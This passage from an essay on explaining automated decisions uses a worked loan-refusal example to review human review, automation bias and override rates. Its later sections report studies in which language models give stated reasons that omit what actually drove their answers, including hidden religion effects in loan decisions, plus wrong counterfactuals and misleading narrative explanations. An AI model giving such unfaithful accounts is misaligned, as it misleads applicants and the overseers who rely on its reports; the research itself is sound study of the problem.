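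An official can make inquiries about a model without following its reasoning. A housing officer could ask whether anyone has tested the system on applicants like this one, how often it was wrong, and whether the local authority uses it for the purpose its developers intended. But the duty to inquire is fairly weak in court. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, even if further questions would have been sensible. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI. Huq thinks the standard can adapt, because a system's reliability becomes central information when an authority relies on the system. The duty binds public authorities, so a refused borrower could not use it against a private bank.

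Even good answers about reliability do not settle an individual case because, as Huang and Grote point out, reliability describes a model's overall track record. If the lender's model is right about 90% of applicants, the reviewer still needs facts to work out whether this applicant is one of the other 10%.

Some of those facts are in the underlying file. The ICO says reviewers should see all the relevant data and the "original facts" that the system used. An error in recording those facts can decide the case. If the lender has recorded the applicant's debt wrongly, a reviewer can find the mistake by checking the loan statement, but not from the model's inputs alone.

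Other facts were never in the model's inputs. The refused applicant may have spent nine years in the same trade before changing employers six months ago, and may have a permanent contract. The ICO wants reviewers to consider whatever additional evidence the person provides. Reviewers have their clearest advantage over a model here, because they can recognise that an unexpected document matters. But without guidance on how much it matters, two reviewers could treat the same contract differently, making the lender's decisions less consistent than the model's.

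### A new decision does not explain the old one

Suppose the refused applicant appeals and sends proof of the nine years and the contract. The reviewer grants the loan and writes that a long record in one trade outweighs a short time with the current employer. These may be the true reasons for the new decision, but they do not explain the score of 23, which did not depend on the applicant's earlier career.

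The limit is easier to miss when the refusal stands. If the reviewer writes that the debt is high and the job is recent, the applicant will take this as an explanation of what the model did. Here it happens to be roughly right, since a lower debt or more months in the job would have raised the score. For the applicant with an income of 46, a debt of 5 and six months in the job, such an explanation would be badly wrong. A reviewer who confirmed that refusal might mention the recent job but would never mention that earning 45 would have been better, because the reviewer cannot see the formula and would have no reason to guess it.

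More skill or time would not remove this limit, because a reviewer works from the applicant's circumstances to a decision without going through the model. The review can show whether the refusal was right, which a counterfactual usually cannot, but not what drove the model's output. If the reviewer approves the applicant who earns 46, the fifteen-point deduction stays in the model, and the next person in the same position gets the same refusal and has to appeal too.

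The ICO recommends monitoring the outcomes of reviews because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. If the lender found that its reviewers kept reversing rejections of people who earned more than 45 and had recently changed jobs, its developers would know which cases to investigate. They would still have to query the model to find the cause, because the reviewers' notes would cover why the applicants were good borrowers and not the model's deduction.

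US credit law treats the model's reasons and the reviewer's reasons separately. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant because of the score must give reasons drawn from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the score is borderline and an employee then refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the employee's assessment. A lender cannot replace the model's reasons with a reviewer's, so adding a reviewer does not solve the problem of an unexplained score.

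### Whether the demand is a double standard

Critics ask why a model must explain its decisions better than a human reviewer does, if the reviewer's reasons are acceptable. Huang and Grote trace this objection to several writers, including Zerilli and colleagues in 2019. These critics argue that a right to explanation demands more transparency from algorithms than public services, companies and even scientists achieve, and that legislators should rethink the right or drop it. Loan officers also decide by processes that nobody can inspect, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be their actual reasons.

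There is good evidence that the reasons people give for a choice can leave out what influenced it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as the reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Their answers were post-hoc explanations with low faithfulness. A clerk who sees "refuse" on the screen and then writes down why the application is weak may be doing the same thing.

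One reply is that people's reasons are useful even when they do not accurately describe how the decision was made. If a loan officer says "your debt is too high", the applicant can try to prove that the figure on file is wrong, and if they succeed, the officer has to change the decision or find another reason. Colleagues can also insist that the officer apply the same reasoning to the next applicant with the same debt, whereas a letter about a model's score does not constrain the model's later decisions. This reply justifies asking an organisation for reasons it will stand behind, but not for a full account of the model's calculations.

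A model's error also affects more people than a loan officer's. An officer with an odd prejudice against recent recruits harms only the applicants that officer handles, who may do better at another branch, while a single model applies its deduction to everybody. The model's errors can also be stranger. People have long experience of how loan officers go wrong and can look for favouritism or fatigue, but few would think to check whether a pay rise from 45 to 46 lowers an applicant's score by fourteen points.

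Finally, a developer can submit the same applicant to a model a thousand times, changing only the income. This test would be impossible with a person, who would remember the earlier versions and might try to appear consistent. It is not unfair to ask more of a model than of a person, because the model can be examined more closely. But this argument supports testing more than explanation, and a critic could accept it while still rejecting a right to individual reasons.

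The objection succeeds against anyone who rejects models because their inner workings are hidden but accepts human decision-makers, whose workings are also hidden. It is much weaker against requirements that apply to both models and people, such as accurate inputs, reasons somebody will defend, and a way to have a wrong decision reversed. It also complicates human review, because if people's stated reasons are unreliable, a lender should not treat a reviewer's note as proof that anyone reconsidered the case. The note would be better evidence if the reviewer recorded a view in it before seeing the score.

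### Blame without control

A reviewer who signs a decision appears responsible for it. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even with little control over what it did. The phrase compares that person to the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash.

The loan example shows how this can happen without any bad intent. Suppose a reviewer approves somebody whom the model refused, and the borrower defaults. The lender's records show the model's refusal, the override and the reviewer's name. If the reviewer instead confirms ten refusals of people who would have repaid, the lender never finds out, because those people never get a loan to repay. A manager who judges reviewers by their visible mistakes will therefore see only the mistakes they make by overriding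 the model, so a reviewer who wants to keep the job is sensible to agree with it. If a wrongly refused applicant later wins in court, the file will contain the signature of a reviewer who was supposed to have considered everything but spent only two minutes on the case.

The law holds the organisation responsible to the applicant. Huq notes that a public authority remains legally responsible for a decision it made with the help of AI, and the Information Commission says the same of companies that delegate work to AI agents. Neither rule stops an organisation from disciplining the employee who signed the decision.

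A similar shift can happen between companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of the UK Parliament, found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee concluded that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible.

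The same principle would protect reviewers. The lender chooses the model, sets the number of cases per day and decides what appears on the screen, so it should be responsible for errors that follow from those choices. The ICO's draft advice to record how the person was involved could help if the record includes how much time the reviewer had and which documents they could open. A record with only a name and a tick would mainly help the lender blame the reviewer.

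## How often human reviewers catch a model's errors

A reviewer with the authority, time and documents to reverse a refusal may still agree with the model when it is wrong. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. An error of commission is following bad advice against the evidence, as when a loan reviewer confirms a refusal although the loan statement shows a smaller debt. A reviewer who never opens a file because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission.

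Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Lenders seldom know this about their refusals, so researchers plant errors, most often in medical cases with a known diagnosis. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of oversight research consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. These studies show what people do in a short test, but reviewers may be less alert months into a routine job.

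### Doctors who received planted errors

In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. A traffic light like this will fail when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

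An earlier trial measured the harm that such errors do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who took part in mid-2025, after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to use advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the flawed ones by about 28 points.

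Experience helps reviewers catch errors more than training did in that trial, but experienced reviewers still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Twelve errors in 40 is a high rate, but readers who see errors less often may be even less prepared for them.

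The average effect of a model's advice can hide this problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 for students). On the overall figures, feedback improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 26% of the time. A hospital could truthfully report that its staff were more accurate with the system, even though they had become worse at recognising the cases it got wrong.

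### Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

An explanation may not help a reviewer notice a model's bad reasoning. In a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for instance diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the advice came with an image highlighting the areas of the X-ray behind it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about two points could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, cites the experiment as evidence that visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased advice.

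The results for lending are similar. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided from eleven facts about the applicant, such as income and loan amount, then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. Some also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP, a counterfactual generator and a what-if tool for testing changed applications. Others had the same tools in a chat interface. Both groups relied too much on the model's advice, and a more fluent chat interface built on a language model made this worse.

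The three researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have looked at several explanations think they understand the model better than they do. They chose a task that laypeople would find familiar, so experienced loan officers might be harder to persuade. But the finding casts some doubt on the idea that people will find a model's errors if they can choose their own questions. An applicant who queries the model to contest a refusal has a strong reason to look for a mistake, whereas a reviewer with many files to review may use the same tool to confirm the answer the model has already given.

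The loan example suggests another reason reviewers miss errors. If the lender's file overstates the applicant's debt, a SHAP chart will correctly show that debt took many points off the score. The refusal will then look justified to the reviewer, who has no reason to doubt the recorded figure.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. These findings suggest giving reviewers something they can check instead of an account of the model's reasoning.

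### Evidence that a reviewer can check

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent example of successful review. A default judgment is a ruling against somebody who did not respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt cases. Its attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements. The files in the study averaged 55 pages.

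The researchers built an assistant that indicates whether each requirement is met and links the answer to quotes and tables in the court file. A program first checks that every quote appears in the file. The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some of the students had the assistant.

The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about a quarter less time. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt balance, which requires searching several documents. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where students working alone had got the answer right. On most requirements they also did slightly better than the assistant by itself, but those differences were not statistically significant.

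Finding a date in 55 pages takes a long time, but confirming that a highlighted date is correct takes seconds. Some lending errors could be checked just as quickly. For example, a reviewer could easily spot a wrongly recorded debt if the screen linked the figure to the page of the loan statement it came from. But no document would show whether the fifteen-point deduction is justified or whether an applicant will repay.

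Citations can also mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical literature. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

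In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have found them convincing because they had already changed their minds. Still, the court assistant's quotes had the advantage of coming from the file of the case under review, where a date is either right or wrong, whereas a textbook passage can be accurate but not apply to the patient.

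### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Reviewers often have to watch for discrimination as well as error. The largest experiment on this comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

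Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group decided without recommendations. A second group saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

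The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Those who decided without a model favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the discriminatory model led professionals to favour men over women and Germans over Italians.

These professionals had unusually good information. The researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The screen also used LIME weights to show how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including a plus for "male" and a minus for "female". This result should worry a lender that relies on a warning and an explanation to stop discriminatory lending.

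Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe them as averse to algorithms rather than as showing automation bias. Both descriptions fit the data, because people can ignore most of a model's advice and still let it shift their choices enough to reverse a preference across a thousand decisions. Money may have contributed, since most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override the model.

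In a US experiment, people imitated the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each round, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. Names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated the candidates' race.

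Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices matched the bias, whichever group it favoured. HR Dive reports that with severely biased recommendations, they were only slightly less biased than the model. The bias therefore came from the advice. Some people who thought the recommendations were poor were still open to their influence. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, a modest gain for an organisation that relies on reviewers to stop discrimination.

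Reviewers can also introduce discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose system marks uncertain predictions for human review. The most troubling case is when the model leans towards approving someone from a protected group and the loan officer overrides it to refuse. A lender that examines only refusals and treats every override as a correction will miss this pattern.

### People and models together

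In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. People who know the subject well are probably also better at telling when to trust the AI.

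Newer medical trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding a human reviewer to an accurate model will improve its decisions.

In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave people case files about criminal defendants, with or without a risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the score made people's predictions more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, reports that the score did not improve accuracy. Both report that the score affected decisions about Black and white defendants differently.

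Evidence from real courts is more useful, because the judges are experienced and their decisions affect real defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in the United States who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* reports that the decisions of these better judges were easier to predict with information the algorithm had not used, which suggests that they knew which extra facts mattered.

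### What an override rate can show

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers reverse the model, but a rate well above zero doesn't show that reviewers are catching its errors. Suppose the lender's model refuses 1,000 people, and 80 of those refusals are wrong. Each reviewer in the table reverses 70 refusals.

| How the reviewer decides | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Wrong refusals that remain |
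|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 30% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones | 24 | 46 | 56 |
| Reverses 7% of all refusals at random | About 6 | About 64 | About 74 |
| Reverses only wrong refusals | 70 | 0 | 10 |

All three have an override rate of 7%, so the rate alone cannot show whether review works. A reviewer can do worse than the random one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

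The first reviewer is much better than chance but still makes more mistakes than corrections. The lender started with 80 wrong decisions and now has 102: the 56 remaining wrong refusals and 46 wrong approvals. The review is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong approval. In a benefits office, where a wrong refusal may leave somebody without food, the review is easily justified.

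If "wrong" means that the applicant would have repaid, the lender will learn something from the 70 new loans. About a third of the first reviewer's borrowers will repay, compared with fewer than a tenth of the random reviewer's. But the repayment results will take years, and they won't show how many wrong refusals are left.

The lender could measure how often reviewers catch errors more quickly by planting some. It could take 50 applicants who deserve loans, raise their recorded debt until the model refuses them, leave the correct figure in the loan statement, and mix these files into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones, the first reviewer would reverse about 15 of the 50 refusals and the random reviewer three or four. The test also needs correct refusals, or a reviewer who approved everyone would get a perfect score. *Data Governance for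 Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known wrong cases in reviewers' training, so the lender could also use these files for that.

Seeding can test only for errors that somebody has thought of. If nobody at the lender knows about the fifteen-point deduction, nobody will plant a case that involves it. It helps to have a second, blind reviewer decide a sample of the same files without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. If the first reviewer confirmed 95% of the refusals but blind reviewers would have refused only 80% of those applicants, the score is probably influencing the first reviewer. Two blind reviewers will also disagree sometimes, so the lender needs to measure that disagreement before it attributes the gap to the score.

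A third test works without knowing the correct answers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* examines whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The lender could show one reviewer the refused applicant's file with the true score of 23, and another reviewer the same file with a score of 33. If changing the score changes the decision for many applicants, the reviewers are mostly following the score.

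Before testing their assistant, Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to re-examine 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. At least three students checked each case independently, and the majority view decided the result. In 4% of cases they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% an inconsistency that should have reduced the amount. Of the 92 cases that the researchers had picked at random from all requests for judgment, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none on those grounds. The original review involved no AI, so automation bias did not cause the court's failure to catch these defects. Spending only four minutes on each file is enough to explain much of that failure.

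### Review outside the laboratory

Few organisations publish tests like these, so most field cases show whether people really reviewed decisions, not how many errors they caught. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, many of them were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions. Most had believed they were using automation only to support human decisions.

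The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers typically told hiring managers to look at every candidate's score and choose who should go forward. In practice, managers concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to review the lowest. In the regulator's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager trained to review them all reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. This makes the rejections automated decisions, even though a human chose the successful candidates in the same recruitment round.

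This way of working saves time, and a manager who needs five people from 500 applications may see no reason to read the bottom 200. But reviewers cannot find wrong rejections among applications they do not read. ICO's *Key findings* also reports that the tension between efficiency and real human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people. The employers took part voluntarily, and the regulator stresses that this was not an audit. Employers with worse practices may have been less willing to talk, so the problem could be more common than the findings suggest.

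Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud, and it argued in a Dutch court case that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this account in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. Because Uber had not proved that the team did much, the appeal court did not need to find out how often the team was wrong.

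In health insurance, the speed of review can be evidence of how closely reviewers check a program's decisions. ProPublica reported in March 2023, from internal documents, that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process helped to pay doctors faster. Opacity was not the obstacle to catching errors, because the program followed fairly simple rules. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, with or without an explanation of the program's decision.

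In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an opaque, self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the score was high. Foreign nationality could raise the score. An official who knows only that an application scored high can look for problems in it, but cannot judge whether the score was justified.

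Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, allows a rare comparison between decisions made with and without people. Between 2013 and 2015, it accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the state later reviewed 40,195 cases the system had decided alone and found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. In another 22,589 cases, in which a person had some part, 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, or staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud. Either way, about 9,900 people were wrongly accused in cases that a person had dealt with.

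### Doubts among financial officials

In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, had questioned whether it is enough for people to check outputs one by one. They suggested that keeping overall accountability for what the systems do matters more.

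Their concern is mainly about generative AI and agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Firms had raised the same problem in February, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), discussed how agents are changing payments and markets. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that having a person check every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

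The argument is weaker for loan refusals. An agent may take thousands of small actions in an hour, but a bank makes far fewer lending decisions, and each one matters to somebody. The bank could afford to have people read the refusals properly if it valued the result enough. Overall accountability also does not find errors by itself. An executive who answers for the loan model will know how many refusals the reviewers reversed, but cannot tell whether they reversed the right ones without seeded cases or blind decisions.

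Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. The evidence suggested that people cannot do most of the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies also do harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and then blame the staff who run it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. Organisations usually introduce the model and the reviewer together instead, and learn how well the reviewer performs only after people have complained.

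## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation of any refusal within seconds. Lenders and public agencies could use one in two ways. The language model may make the decision itself, perhaps from an application written in ordinary prose, and then explain it. Or another system, such as a boosted-tree model or a set of eligibility rules, may make the decision, and the language model only puts the result into words. Staff can check the explanation against the deciding system in the second case, but in the first they have only the language model's own account to rely on.

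### Why stated reasons need not be the real ones

A language model writes one likely word after another. If it answers "refuse" and then explains why, the explanation is a likely continuation of text that ends in a refusal. It does not have to draw on the computation that produced "refuse".

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the input for the words that follow. But the answer can also come from computation that does not appear in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that faithful reasoning must, among other things, affect the answer and include every important cause. They describe a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment and reaches a right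 answer that does not follow from its written steps.

To test whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its decision, researchers usually add one factor to the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the factor (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

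The rates depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, marked the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another. The studies therefore show that models often leave out a real cause, but they do not show that models improved between 2025 and 2026.

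In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. A refused applicant would normally receive only the final answer.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to lending. They had seven language models decide on up to 2,500 invented loan applications, then changed one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one application and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

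Another language model wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than the intended attribute. Most decisions did not change, but the explanations of those that did would have looked ordinary to a loan officer. A lender has good cause to investigate if a model's reasoning mentions religion, but religion may have affected the decision even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

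### Counterfactuals that a model states about itself

A lender can ask a language model that decides on loans what change to an application would have reversed its decision, then test the answer by running the altered application through the model. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such answers from seven models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. They ran the models on every possible combination of those facts, so they knew the smallest change that would have altered each prediction.

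When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, nearly all the answers changed the prediction, but only 2.9% made the smallest possible change. OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the data 46% of the time when asked what would raise a house's predicted price above 1.5 million dollars. A similar answer for the refused applicant in the loan example would be an income of 200, no debt and two years in the job, which is true but useless as advice.

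When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models mostly changed too little. In the income data, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. In the loan example, a comparable answer would be to reduce the debt to 9.5, which raises the score only to 24. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time, so random variation does not explain the failures.

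Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own classification of it changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on this task in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model succeeded about 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The researchers measured how close the edited texts were to the originals, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so their results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues.

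Mayne and colleagues suspect that models are poor at giving counterfactual explanations of their own decisions because ordinary training never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) improved models' predictions of their own behaviour in new settings by training them on the measured effects of edited prompts. A lender should still test each counterfactual on the model before sending it.

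### Putting another system's decision into words

A language model can turn a table of SHAP values for another model's decision into a letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education. They gave each language model the person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP values.

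In the credit data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction of a factor's effect 98% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 60.5%. In most errors across the four datasets, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Having no checking account, for example, counted in favour of the German credit applicants, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods". *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives a worked credit example in which the letter reversed three of the four effects that could be checked, including that of income.

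These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini usually misdescribed the effect of having one to five years' experience, a level of experience more common among women. It correctly stated the direction of the most important factor for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding people's gender from the language model would not prevent this, because the error depends on experience.

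A program can catch many of these mistakes. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. A letter that passes this check is faithful to the table but not necessarily to the model, because the table leaves out information such as how income and time in the job interact in the loan example.

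### When a true reason is not enough

Eligibility rules make a stricter test possible, because a program can work out every reason for a refusal exactly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) used seven rule systems, three for US public benefits and four for access to computer systems. Twenty language models, which were given the rules in most cases, wrote 141,750 explanations of invented refusals. Another language model listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons. A program then checked whether any change to those facts could lead to approval without changing what the person had asked for. Arunkumar calls an explanation that passes this check recourse valid.

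In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars them. Gemma-4-12B explained that their assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse them because of the home.

Unlike systems with separate rules, all of which an applicant has to satisfy, the loan model adds everything into one score, so a large enough cut in debt can make up for a short time in the job. In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. The table covers 210 refusals that Arunkumar selected because they had several reasons.

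| Language models | Explanations that named enough to make approval possible |
|---|---|
| 11 smaller open models | 23–70% |
| Four larger open models | 44–97% |
| Four of these open models when allowed to reason at length first | 89–99% |
| Five commercial models | 92–99% |

The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons. Checking whether the explanations were accurate did not reveal the problem. Whether an explanation cited a true reason predicted its recourse validity no better than chance, and language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of a sample as correct. But when Arunkumar asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly.

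Recourse validity is also a lenient measure, because it counts an explanation as a success if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if the explanation recommends a different change. When Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, following the advice led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases. No advice could have worked in 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons, depending on the programme, because facts that the person could not change, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal.

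These cases give equal weight to every combination of facts, so the percentages don't measure how often real claimants receive useless advice, but they do show that an agency should not judge its letters by accuracy alone. Asking for every applicable rule raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Giving three smaller models the full list of reasons raised their average recourse validity to 95%. An agency that can run its rules as a program should therefore compute the reasons itself and use the language model only for the wording. A lender with an opaque model has no such list, but it can test the advice by running the changed application through the model.

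### Free text and changing outputs

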